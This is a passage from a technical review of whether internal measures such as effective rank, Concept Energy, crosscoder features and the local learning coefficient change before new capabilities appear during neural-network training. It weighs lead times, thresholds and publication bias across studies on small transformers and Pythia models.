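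Better prompts could close some of these gaps. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, and proposes using gradient descent to find prompts automatically. However, an optimised prompt might supply the ability instead of revealing that the model already had it. Running the same search on earlier checkpoints would help distinguish these cases. If the search succeeds just as easily on a nearly untrained model, the prompt is probably supplying the ability. Someone also has to decide which capability to look for before the search starts.

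## Many capabilities at once, and ordinary language-model pretraining

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task, and researchers chose an internal measure to suit it. A language model learns many things at once from the same stream of text, so an internal change could be related to any of them. Billa trained small transformers on eight tasks at once to test whether general-purpose measures could still give a separate warning for each, then looked for the same warnings in public language models.

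### Eight tasks in one network

The tasks were copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, finding the parity of a bit string, adding, multiplying, and finding the remainder after dividing by a small prime. Each had three levels of difficulty, such as adding one-, two- or three-digit numbers. Billa trained models of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on a mixture of all the tasks. A capability counted as present once accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed there for three checkpoints.

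Eight tasks, three difficulties and five sizes give 120 emergence events. The three difficulties of a task are closely related, so Billa counts only about 40 events as independent. Even 40 may be too many, because all the tasks in one model share the same weights and training run.

### Effective rank and its early collapse

The measure that did best was effective rank. Put a model's activations in a table with one row per example. They spread by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and the table's singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure these amounts. Then

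effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σσ

If all three singular values are equal, the effective rank is exactly 3. If they are 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.9, because most of the spread lies along one direction. Computing it requires no labels or knowledge of the mechanism. But Billa computed it separately on examples of each task, so someone still has to choose the tasks.

Effective rank fell steeply at the start of training and then recovered. Its lowest value depended on the task. For remainders, it was about 2 in models of every size, which Billa links to the two dimensions needed to place numbers on a circle. This only loosely matches the rotation method, because the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies, and therefore ten dimensions.

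Billa tested whether a measure was a precursor by comparing its changes between checkpoints with the changes in accuracy and finding the lag at which the two series correlated best. If changes in rank correlated best with changes in accuracy 500 steps later, rank led by 500 steps. Effective rank led in 75 to 100 per cent of the cases on the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and remainders). The local learning coefficient led in none of 24 cases, and measures of curvature lagged behind accuracy. A weakness of this method is that two unrelated curves that each move once will also have a best lag.

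Billa later added a sixth model size and a simpler rule, which counts effective rank as a precursor if it reaches its lowest point before the capability appears. At the middle difficulty, effective rank met this rule for every hard task in every size with three random seeds (54 of 54 cases). Curvature, which had previously lagged, also led in all eight hard cases in the smallest model when computed on each task's own examples, but it fluctuated too much between checkpoints to be a practical alarm.

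The simpler rule is easy to satisfy because the collapse comes early in every run, while the hard tasks take thousands of steps to learn. The collapse will therefore nearly always come first, even if it is unrelated to the task. Billa also left out the one hard case that the smallest model never learned, two-digit multiplication, so the perfect score doesn't measure false alarms.

Billa tested whether capabilities depend on the earlier internal changes by freezing one layer at a time for the first 1,000 training steps in the smallest model, but the results were inconclusive. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer made it appear 8,000 steps earlier. In a rerun with another seed, freezing either layer delayed it.

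### Comparing rank with a continuous score

Billa also used the log-probability of the right answer to date when the capabilities appeared. The table shows the share of hard-task cases, across all three difficulties, in which effective rank reached its lowest point before the behaviour appeared.

| Parameters | Log-probability 25% of the way to its final value | 50% of the way | 75% of the way | Accuracy of 50% |
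|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 89% |

In the larger models, the log-probability of the correct answers had usually made half its total improvement before effective rank reached its low point. Billa defends the accuracy criterion because a model at that halfway point typically gets no more than 15 per cent of answers right, so it cannot yet do the task. That is a fair definition of the capability, but the low point in effective rank still doesn't work as an early warning, since anyone scoring log-probabilities would have seen movement first. Some of that movement may have been equally uninformative, because a model can gain a lot of log-probability just by learning that the answer consists of digits.

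Linear probes also seemed to show hidden knowledge, but much of the gap between probe and model accuracy could come from scoring the probes by token and the models by whole answer. At the last checkpoint before two-digit addition emerged, probes recovered 75 to 84 per cent of the correct output tokens, while the models got 29 to 49 per cent of whole answers right. A model that got each digit right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get 64 per cent of the two-digit answers and 51 per cent of the three-digit answers right.

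### Predicting which task comes next

Early effective rank distinguished hard tasks from easy ones well but ordered the easy ones poorly. Among easy tasks, Billa found a concordance (the share of task pairs ranked in the right order) of 27 per cent. In the later analysis, predictions within a difficulty class were no better than chance.

Billa's predictions from one model size to another also usually failed where the order of the tasks reversed, and were right in only 26 per cent of those cases. For example, in the 405,000-parameter model, six-bit parity emerged at step 900 and one-digit addition at step 2,000. In the 7.4-million-parameter model, addition emerged first, at step 1,500, and parity at step 3,700.

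The order in which tasks emerge may be steadier in larger models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that tasks emerged in a fairly consistent order in several families of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Tasks with similar function vectors, the compact task representations that some attention heads carry, also had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict the curves of held-out composite tasks. This method uses internals to forecast behaviour, but it relies on similarity to tasks whose curves are already known, so it doesn't require the internal change to come first.

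### The same collapse in Pythia

Billa then examined Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters and found the same overall pattern. On the prompts from seven benchmarks, effective rank fell by 50 to 90 per cent, reached its low point between steps 32 and 256, and partly recovered. The benchmarks kept the same order of effective rank in the two smaller models and nearly the same order in the largest, but none showed a precursor of its own.

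Billa's initial explanation was that the small models had trained directly on the tasks used to test them, whereas ordinary pretraining text is not matched to a benchmark in this way. The later explanation was that the seven benchmarks were easy for models of this size, and a model learns an easy task while the collapse is still under way, so no gap can open.

To test this, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose logical deduction, in which a model must work out an ordering from several clues. Pythia-2.8B scored 0 per cent up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000, the end of training. Effective rank on the same prompts was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, which Billa counts as a lead of about 49,000 steps.

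This is weak evidence for a precursor. Billa picked the task because it emerged late, and anything that emerges at step 50,000 comes after a collapse seen on every benchmark in the first few hundred steps. The 410-million-parameter model gives a stronger reason for doubt. Its effective rank collapsed at the same step to a similar low point, yet its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then dropped to 4 per cent. The collapse therefore did not distinguish a model that kept the capability from one that lost most of it.

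There are other possible reasons for the missing precursors:

- *Small external test sets.* On 100 questions, chance alone moves a score of about 50 per cent by around 5 points, which can hide the timing of a modest improvement.
- *Gradual capabilities.* A benchmark score that climbs over most of training has no sharp rise for an internal change to precede.
- *Shared representations.* If many tasks use the same representations, a change on one benchmark's prompts will appear on all of them.

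Billa's data fit the last of these best. Ordering the benchmarks by effective rank gave very similar results in the smallest and largest models at 71 of their 72 shared checkpoints. A measure that keeps the same order throughout training probably reflects the kind of text in the prompts more than what the model has learned to do with them.

Differences between seeds make it harder to forecast when a capability will emerge. Baherwani and colleagues followed ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models learned to complete a repeated series of numbers at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. An early collapse could predict the timing in each run only if it differed between runs in some way that nobody has yet identified. The relevant attention patterns did vary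 with the capability, but they appeared at the same time as it, not before.

Effective rank also predicts a finished model's performance only imperfectly. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 small models and measured the effective rank of each one's unembedding matrix, which converts the last activations into scores for each token. Effective rank was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance on tasks. This comparison is between models, so it doesn't show which change comes first during training.

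### When the loss acts on a concept

A measure tied to a particular concept might do better in ordinary pretraining than one that summarises all the activations. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 concepts, including part of speech, types of named entity and how common a token is, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

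For each concept, they trained a linear probe, whose weights pick out k of the d dimensions of the activations. They then computed the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, which shows the directions in which a small change would affect the loss most. If π is the share of the squared gradient that falls within the concept's dimensions, then

engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

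Concept Energy = engagement for the concept − engagement for random labels

A part-of-speech probe uses 15 dimensions. Pythia-410M's activations have 1,024, so 15 random dimensions would capture about 1.5 per cent of the squared gradient. If the probe's 15 capture 6 per cent, engagement is about 2. Concept Energy subtracts the score of a control probe trained on random labels for the same words, which removes the effect of memorising a label for each word. If the control scores 1, the Concept Energy is about 1.

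The team compared Concept Energy with the steepest rise in the probe's own score. The result depended heavily on how they dated the energy.

| Event in the Concept Energy curve | Pythia-410M: before / same time / after | Pythia-1B: before / same time / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

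Wang and colleagues prefer the first peak because their hypothesis is about when the loss first acts on a concept. That is reasonable, but the curve had more than one peak in about 45 per cent of cases (counting each layer separately), so someone watching the run could not tell whether the first peak was the one that mattered.

These comparisons are between two internal measures. To compare internal measures with behaviour, the team used subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M. The probe's score rose fastest around step 297, Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, and accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose fastest around step 1,414. Concept Energy therefore peaked about 1,060 steps before accuracy rose fastest, a lead equal to 75 per cent of the training steps up to that point.

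This is the clearest example of an internal change preceding a grammatical capability in a next-token model, although the dates are rough. Step 1,414 is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The researchers measured behaviour by accuracy and did not use a continuous score, such as the difference in log-probability between the two sentences. An ordinary probe would have signalled the capability slightly earlier than Concept Energy did.

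Part of the probe's early rise may also reflect cues other than the subject. A baseline that used only the last word before the verb predicted the verb's number correctly 85 per cent of the time, and the probe did better only after roughly 1,000 steps, close to when the behaviour changed. The control probe should remove much of the last word's contribution, but possibly not all of it.

In all six comparisons, Concept Energy also peaked before the model's predictions came closest to simple statistics of single tokens, pairs and triplets. But the predictions had been moving towards those statistics for some time by then, so the internal peak may not have preceded the start of the behavioural change.

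### Following features with crosscoders

Probes find only concepts that researchers have thought to label. A crosscoder instead learns a large dictionary of features and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the version used on checkpoints, all checkpoints share the features, but each has its own vector for every feature:

activation at checkpoint t ≈ Σ f_i(x) · W_i(t) + b(t)

Here f_i(x) is how strongly feature i is active on input x, and the length of the vector W_i(t) measures how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint t. If a feature forms halfway through training, its vector is near zero before then.

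Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on one middle layer of Pythia-160M and one of Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features were present at random initialization, dipped around step 128 and later faded. The dip falls within the period when Billa saw effective rank collapse, so two quite different methods detect a change in that period. Most other features began to form around step 1,000.

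By that time, the models had already learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and their training loss had fallen close to the lowest value that these statistics alone allow. The largest early improvement in the outputs therefore came before most features existed.

Previous-token features then appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues point out that this order fits the way induction depends on previous-token heads. But Pythia models can copy repeated random sequences by about step 1,000, thousands of steps before these induction features appeared. The features may be later refinements, or the circuit's first version may not have met the strict rule the team used to identify induction features in that layer.

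Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance on subject-verb agreement, induction and a task that requires identifying the right person in a sentence. Keeping only a few tens restored it. These results support the claim that performance depends on the features. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. The team did not measure how long before the task score improved the features formed.

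In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared internal changes with task scores more directly, using one-billion-parameter models from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. In Pythia, accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion, and the middle-layer activations changed sharply over the same period. As far as the checkpoints can show, the internal change coincided with the change in behaviour. Because the researchers selected checkpoints where scores or activations shifted, their crosscoders were not designed to find an earlier change.

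To find when each feature mattered, they estimated how much removing it would shift the model's preference for the right verb, then calculated each of three checkpoints' share of the total effect. For a feature representing the singular noun "woman", the shares were 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. For a preposition feature, they were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it became important only long after agreement accuracy had levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for different languages merged in a similar way. Performance was about the same at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but the languages shared many more of their important features at the later checkpoint.

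Neither crosscoder could have been used to monitor a first run in progress. Each feature's activity depends on activations from every checkpoint in the set, including the last, so the dictionary can't be trained until the run finishes. A crosscoder trained only on the checkpoints so far would avoid this problem, but it would have to detect features while they were still weak.

### Changes long after the behaviour

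Some large internal changes come late in pretraining and so look like precursors to whatever improves next. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between Pythia-410M's average activations on the two sentences in pairs such as "She can swim" and "Can she swim?" The distance grew through training and rose sharply around step 64,000.

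Chen and colleagues link this rise to better scores on reasoning benchmarks. Their account of language modelling is inconsistent. They write in one place that the distance tracks gains in next-word prediction and in another that it does not correlate closely with perplexity (a measure computed from the loss). Perplexity had dropped most steeply early in training. The checkpoints were spaced roughly exponentially, so the rise could have happened well before or after step 64,000. The model also improved little on some of the reasoning tasks. At best, the rise coincided with some benchmark gains. It came long after basic grammar, since models of this size had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000.

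The distance may also rise simply because all activations grow during training, which would increase the distances between them. Comparing pairs of unrelated sentences would show whether the effect is specific to structure.

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, used a stricter baseline. Wilam followed 169 pieces of Python grammar through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B and recorded the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most to each. Measuring every set of neurons twice, with separate batches of prompts, showed how much two sets differ through noise alone.

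For 16 of these constructs, the grammar fixes or strongly constrains the next token, as with the colon in a Python loop. The loss on those tokens settled within the first 4 per cent of training, but the model came to rely more on the neurons. Removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing a random set did at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at 2 trillion. For all 169 constructs, the membership of the set was still changing at the end of training, although Wilam had predicted that it would settle.

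The first checkpoint came at 4 billion tokens, when nearly all the constructs already had a well-defined set of neurons, so the study can't show whether those sets formed before the model learned the grammar. It does show that the neurons a model relies on can change while its behaviour stays stable. By the end, removing the neurons that had mattered at 84 billion tokens did no clearly greater damage than removing random ones, although the model's handling of the grammar had stayed the same.

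## What the cases share, where they differ and how much warning they give

In the code model, the neurons behind each piece of grammar kept changing after the model had learned it. In most of the other cases, the internal change came before the capability, but by widely varying margins. In Howe's small language models, the previous-token head appeared about five sixths of the way through the training that led up to in-context learning. At the other extreme, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reports that a Pythia model's effective rank collapsed and recovered about 49,000 steps before the model had begun to solve logical deduction problems, at step 50,000.

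In the table, "share" means the lead divided by all the training up to the behavioural onset.

| Case | Internal change, then behaviour | Lead | Share | Onset rule set in advance? | Did anyone block the change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity, Barak and colleagues | A weight moves further than noise would move it, then error falls | Not measured | – | No | No |
| Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues | The rotation circuit starts to form, then test loss drops | 8,000 of 9,400 epochs | 85% | No | Only indirectly, by removing weight decay |
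| SCAN commands and brackets, Xu | Curvature jumps, then test accuracy stays above 98% | 200 to 112,000 steps | 17–98% | Yes, in earlier experiments | Yes, by suppressing part of the gradient |
| Two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues | Previous-token heads strengthen, then in-context learning improves | 2,000 of 8,500 steps | 24% | No | No |
| Thirty runs on an artificial language, Howe | Previous-token score reaches 0.10, then copying improves by 2 nats | 975 steps (median) | 15% | Yes | No |
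| Grammar in BERT, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues | Attention links related words, then BLiMP accuracy rises | At most about 10,000 of 30,000 steps | At most 33% | No, it needs the later curve | Yes, by penalising the attention |
| Factual recall, Zucchet and colleagues | Attention to names rises, then recall improves | Not measured | – | No | No, but supplying it removed the plateau |
| Binary addition, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* | A probe can read the carry, then the loss drops | Not measured | – | No | No |
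| Small blue circles, Park and colleagues | An edited prompt vector works, then ordinary prompts do | About 2,000 of 8,000 steps | 25% | No | No |
| Agreement in Pythia-410M, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues | Concept Energy peaks, then accuracy rises fastest | About 1,060 of 1,414 steps | 75% | No, it needs the later curve | No |
| Logical deduction in Pythia-2.8B, Billa | Effective rank recovers, then accuracy reaches 24% | About 49,000 of 50,000 steps | 98% | No, Billa chose a task that emerged late | No |

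Researchers tried to block the change directly in only two of these cases, BERT's grammar and the curvature in Xu's study. Xu suppressed part of the gradient and concludes that this part is necessary for grokking, but the results show only that it helps. When Xu projected it out, both networks still grokked, the SCAN network at about step 28,500 and the bracket network at about step 4,500. Oddly, a milder penalty on the same part stopped the SCAN network from grokking within the training budget.

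The strength of the evidence also depends on how much a researcher claims. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without multilayer perceptrons, but medium and correlational for large models.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The rotation circuit's share is more than five times the previous-token head's, but the two leads were counted from different kinds of starting point. Nanda and colleagues counted from epoch 1,400, where a curve first began to move, and they chose that boundary after seeing the whole run. Howe counted from the point where a head put 10 per cent of its attention on the previous token, a level set in advance. A rising curve starts to move before it reaches any particular level, so counting from the first movement gives a longer lead. The choice of measure also matters,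 because in the same addition run the concentration of the weights on a few frequencies rose sharply only during cleanup, which would make the lead about zero.

The two-layer language model's 24 per cent is a distance between stage boundaries, and each onset could lie anywhere inside its stage. If the internal onset falls between steps a₀ and a₁, and the behavioural onset between b₀ and b₁, then

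b₀ − a₁ ≤ L ≤ b₁ − a₀

If the previous-token heads began to strengthen between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and in-context learning began to improve between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the lead could be from zero to 10,500 steps. The longest lead would be 62 per cent of the training steps completed when in-context learning began to improve.

The warning, measured as a share of the training needed to learn a behaviour, also depends on how hard the behaviour is to learn. In Billa's models, effective rank collapsed within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task. The 85-million-parameter model learned to multiply one-digit numbers by step 500 and two-digit numbers by step 43,000. If effective rank reached its low point at step 400 on both tasks, the share would be 20 per cent for one-digit numbers and 99 per cent for two-digit numbers, only because the two-digit task took longer to learn.

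Lead times can be compared when one researcher applies the same rules to the same runs. Howe did this in comparing the previous-token head's lead of 975 steps with a loss threshold's lead of 50 steps.

### What moves a lead time

One of Xu's bracket runs shows how much the lead can depend on the behavioural threshold. Test accuracy first passed 98 per cent at step 900, the same step at which the curvature alarm went off. Accuracy then fluctuated around 98 per cent and did not stay above it for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900. The lead is zero if the first crossing counts, but under Xu's stricter three-evaluation rule it is 11,000 steps, or 92 per cent of those 11,900 steps.

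Varying the threshold on a score can miss a problem with the score itself. When Billa moved the accuracy threshold between 30 and 70 per cent, effective rank still changed before accuracy reached the threshold on every hard task. With log-probability as the score instead, effective rank never changed before the score had made 25 per cent of its total improvement, but always changed before it had made 90 per cent.

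Thresholds can also be absolute or relative. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses both a fixed accuracy and a fraction of the model's best score. An observer can calculate a relative threshold only after training ends, and a single outlier can distort it. Howe first dated copying in Pythia to the point where each run reached half its maximum, but switched to a fixed threshold because this rule failed for one model with a late outlier.

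Capabilities can also fade during training. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training. Baherwani and colleagues count a capability only if the final model still has it, and they date it from the first checkpoint whose top prediction is right. They date each prompt separately because different prompts give slightly different dates.

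Widely spaced checkpoints can leave the lead almost undetermined, as they did for copying in OLMo-2. Denser checkpoints reduce this problem but don't remove it. Billa estimates that coarser sampling can move the low point of effective rank by a few hundred steps. That shift hardly matters for a capability that appears at step 43,000, but for one that appears at step 500, it could reverse the order of the low point and the capability.

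Changing the batch size affects a lead measured in steps differently from one measured in tokens. Halving the batch size made Howe's lead 2.35 times as long in steps, but each step then covered half as many tokens, so the lead in tokens grew by less than a fifth. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long in both units.

The precursor and the capability slowed down together in Howe's runs, which kept the share fairly steady, but in Xu's SCAN runs the share rose from 53 per cent at the highest learning rate to 97 per cent at the lowest (one run each). Across all 11 runs with an alarm, the alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000 and grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000, so most of the extra lead came from later grokking.

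The exponent in Xu's scaling law is also not evidence that the alarm tracks progress towards grokking. Xu fitted the lead on SCAN as proportional to the grokking time raised to the power 1.18, and treats an exponent above 1 as a robust property of grokking. But an alarm that went off at step 1,000 in every run, regardless of what the network was learning, would give an exponent of about 1.21 by the same fit. Xu's alarm did come somewhat later in the slowest run, so it isn't simply a fixed timer.

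Researchers who try many measures will usually find one that moves early. If five unrelated measures each had an even chance of moving before the behaviour in a given run, at least one would do so 97 per cent of the time. Adding more runs doesn't solve this problem if a measure always moves near the start of training, as effective rank does. In Billa's smallest model, three of five measures moved before the behaviour in all eight hard cases.

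Testing a measure on a second task reveals more. Xu tracked how much of the weights' movement was along a single direction. On the bracket task, this share began to fall 2,300 steps before the network grokked, but on SCAN it was still rising when grokking occurred.

### How much longer to wait after an alarm

When an alarm goes off, an observer knows the current training step and wants to know how much longer the capability will take to appear. The relevant quantity is the ratio of the step at which the behaviour appears to the step at which the alarm went off.

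| Alarm | Runs | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head or combined signal, Howe | 80 | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| Curvature on SCAN, Xu | 11 | 1.8 | 38 |
| Curvature on brackets, Xu | 15 | 1.2 | 44 |

Based on the SCAN ratios, a curvature alarm at step 1,000 would mean grokking anywhere between step 1,800 and step 38,000. Xu varied the learning rate much more than Howe did, which widens the range, but the ratios also differ between runs with the same settings. In one set of three bracket runs, they ranged from 2.1 to 44. Another SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 without an alarm.

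The previous-token head gives much less warning but allows a much better forecast of when the capability will arrive. An early signal is a poor basis for that forecast, but it could still help in deciding when to start testing a model more often, provided that false alarms are rare.

### Four reasons for a lag

In most of these cases, during part of training, the usual test reflects little or nothing of what the network has already learned. The reason differs between cases and affects which measure should change first.

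In sparse parity, the gradient favours the relevant bits from the start, but this signal must grow before it noticeably affects the outputs. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a broader theory for two-layer networks, in which training alternates between plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. During a plateau, a quantity called utility rises while the loss barely changes. Each drop corresponds to a newly learned feature, and the theory predicts the order and timing of the drops.

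If a weak signal causes the lag, the weights should move in a consistent direction before the capability appears. A general-purpose measure could detect this movement if the observer knew how far noise alone would move the weights. The lag should shrink or disappear when the signal is strong from the start, as it is for many parity functions when each input bit has its own bias.

Modular addition presents a different obstacle: a memorised solution masks the general one on unseen pairs. A measure that separates the two solutions should change before performance on unseen pairs improves, as restricted and excluded loss did. Training loss should give no warning, since both solutions fit the training examples. A network that sees each example only once has little opportunity to memorise it, so it should not show this kind of lag.

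Preventing memorisation does not necessarily remove the whole delay before a network generalises. Nanda and colleagues found that, with enough data, training and test loss fell together, but both still fell sharply only some way into training. Learning sparse parity can also involve both memorisation and a plateau. When Barak and colleagues reused a small set of strings and applied weight decay, their networks first overfitted and only later generalised. With fresh strings in every batch, the networks went through a plateau but did not memorise.

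Other capabilities need several parts in place before the outputs improve much. An induction head has to find the right token and copy it, binary addition needs the carry as well as both input bits, and factual recall needs attention to the name as well as the stored fact. BERT's grammar is probably another example, although its loss began to fall as soon as the attention structure formed. Measures of the separate parts should change before the behaviour does, while a measure of the complete circuit should change at the same time as the behaviour, as the prefix-matching score did.

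The order in which the parts form is harder to predict. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* reports that features at early positions formed first in addition and multiplication, but those at later positions formed first in breadth-first search. A part that is useful by itself can also form even if the rest never do, as the previous-token head did in Howe's second language.

This kind of lag should be absent when the other parts already exist or when the test scores each part separately, and it should be short on easy tasks. Billa's models learned to copy, reverse and compare digits within 1,100 steps, during or soon after the collapse in effective rank. Whether a plateau appears can also depend on which models a researcher plots. On the graph problems in *Quiet Feature Learning*, separate slow and fast phases became clear only when the team kept the model size fixed instead of choosing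 the best size for each compute budget.

Park and colleagues' image models had an ability that ordinary prompts did not bring out. A better prompt should reveal such an ability about as early as any internal measure, because the models mainly lack a connection between the usual description and the ability. The multiple-choice experiment by Zhao, Qin and colleagues may be a related case. Some copies scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, whatever else they knew.

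None of these explanations fits the early collapse in effective rank, which happened on both easy and hard tasks. Nobody has shown what a network still has to do after the collapse before it can solve a hard task, or why that work depends on the collapse.

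## Capabilities nobody anticipated

The early collapse in effective rank was easy to detect, but nobody knows what it leads to, if anything. In nearly every other case, researchers avoided this problem by starting with a capability they knew the network had learned, such as modular addition, copying or subject-verb agreement, and searching its earlier checkpoints for signs of it. To get warning of an unwanted capability, developers would have to work in the other direction, from an internal change to a capability they may have no test for.

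### What an observer has to know first

Measures differ in how much someone has to know before training starts.

| Type of measure | Examples | What the observer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Built from a finished circuit | Restricted loss in modular addition, prefix-matching scores | How the mechanism works in a trained network |
| Probe for an intermediate result | The carry in binary addition | A list of intermediate results, with labelled examples |
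| General formula applied to one task | Effective rank on a task's prompts, class separation before the output layer | Which task to track and, for class separation, the right answers |
| General formula applied to the training data | Largest weight change, curvature, local learning coefficient | Only the training data, and how the measure behaves when the network has nothing to learn |

Knowledge of a circuit can apply to new models. Howe could watch for previous-token heads because other researchers had already worked out the mechanism behind induction. But as Howe points out, most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and finding one would take separate research into how the capability works.

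Even a measure that uses only the training data depends on which examples it includes. Suppose a new skill lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000. The average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats, so a measure based on it would probably barely change. An observer could compute the measure on a smaller set of examples in which the skill matters more, but choosing that set requires a guess about the skill.

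The same difficulty applies to a method that looks for examples whose losses begin to rise and fall together during training. The reasoning is that a new skill should affect many examples at once, so their losses should become linked while the skill is still too weak to lower them. The method can only find skills that matter for the examples it tracks. Hennick and Corlouer developed a measure of this kind and applied it to four known types of transition. Howe objects that they did not report lead times or false-alarm rates, or compare the measure with simpler signals.

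### Runs that nobody writes up

Starting from a known capability also makes precursors look more reliable than they are. A full test would need examples of all four combinations in this table.

| | The capability arrives | The capability does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal change detected** | Most published cases | Xu's operations that never grokked, Howe's second artificial language |
| **No internal change detected** | One of Xu's SCAN runs | Howe's runs without repeated passages |

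Researchers who start from a capability that has already appeared miss any internal changes that no capability followed. If they find no earlier change, they probably have less to publish.

Suppose that, over many training runs, a measure jumps 100 times and a recognisable capability follows 10 of the jumps. If researchers write up only those 10, the measure seems to have worked every time, but someone who predicted a capability after every jump would have been wrong 90 times. Suppose another 30 capabilities arrived without a jump. The measure then missed three quarters of the capabilities, and readers could not learn that from the published cases either. Calculating the real rates would require results from runs that nobody has reported.

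Howe is an exception and published a list of eleven failed predictions, measures and scoring rules alongside the successes. Even the artificial language in which the previous-token head was misleading took three attempts to design. The first was so hard to learn that the head had no use, and the second gave the networks so much else to learn that induction didn't form in the time allowed.

Howe recommends that developers measure false alarms in future by building a library of training runs in which a capability cannot form, like the ones without repeated passages. This could work for a capability that somebody has named, but developers would not know what to remove from the data to prevent one that nobody has thought of.

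### The learning coefficient as an "unsupervised" measure

Someone who does not know which capability to look for might still notice that something in the network is changing, identify what is forming, or forecast what the model will be able to do. Researchers have shown that they can notice such changes in small networks. They have sometimes also identified what was forming, by using a general-purpose measure to find where to look and then examining the network. Nobody has shown that they can forecast a capability they could not already test.

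Hoogland and colleagues describe the local learning coefficient as an "unsupervised" alternative to the measures that Barak's and Nanda's teams designed for particular tasks. Like those measures, it can reveal developments that the loss does not show, but researchers can use it without first understanding the mechanism.

Their reason for expecting it to respond to new structure comes from Bayesian statistics. For a region of possible weights, the free energy is approximately

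F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss in that region and λ is the learning coefficient. Bayesian inference favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 10 higher. The simple solution wins until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. The preferred solution then switches, and the coefficient jumps.

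This explains why the coefficient should change when a network changes its solution, but not why it should change beforehand. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues accept that its connection to ordinary training still needs explaining. The coefficient fell in some stages, which they call an open problem for the theory.

The best example of noticing a change first and identifying it later comes from their second model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Its prompts contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and it had to predict the output for a new input. After it learned to do this, the learning coefficient dropped sharply while performance on typical prompts kept improving. The team looked for what else had changed and found the model was getting worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its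 final normalisation layer had also shrunk to zero.

A developer who looked only at the ordinary test loss would have missed this drop in robustness. But the drop happened during the same stages as the fall in the coefficient, so the coefficient was not shown to change first. The researchers also had to think of testing large inputs, because the coefficient does not indicate which behaviour is changing.

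Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage of either model, and they acknowledge that each of those stages could have been a false alarm or contained something their tests did not cover. They expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the coefficient enough to produce separate stages. A dangerous capability that affected little of the training text could therefore form without producing a separate stage.

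The choice of general-purpose measure also matters. The learning coefficient showed clear stage boundaries in the regression model, but standard statistics of the loss landscape's curvature did not. Each boundary is a brief plateau in the coefficient's curve, so an observer could confirm one only after the curve had started moving again.

### Whether every transition gives a warning

Researchers have also debated informally whether an algorithm can be detected in a network before the transition in which the network learns it. On the more hopeful view, the gradient pushes the network towards the right algorithm from early in training, so a weak version builds up among the network's other computations but has little effect on the outputs until it is nearly correct. Sparse parity and the rotation circuit in modular addition fit this description.

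A more cautious view is that measures such as the learning coefficient can show a transition under way before performance changes, but perhaps not early enough to detect a structure when it starts to form. In that case, researchers might be able to identify the structure only from the transition itself.

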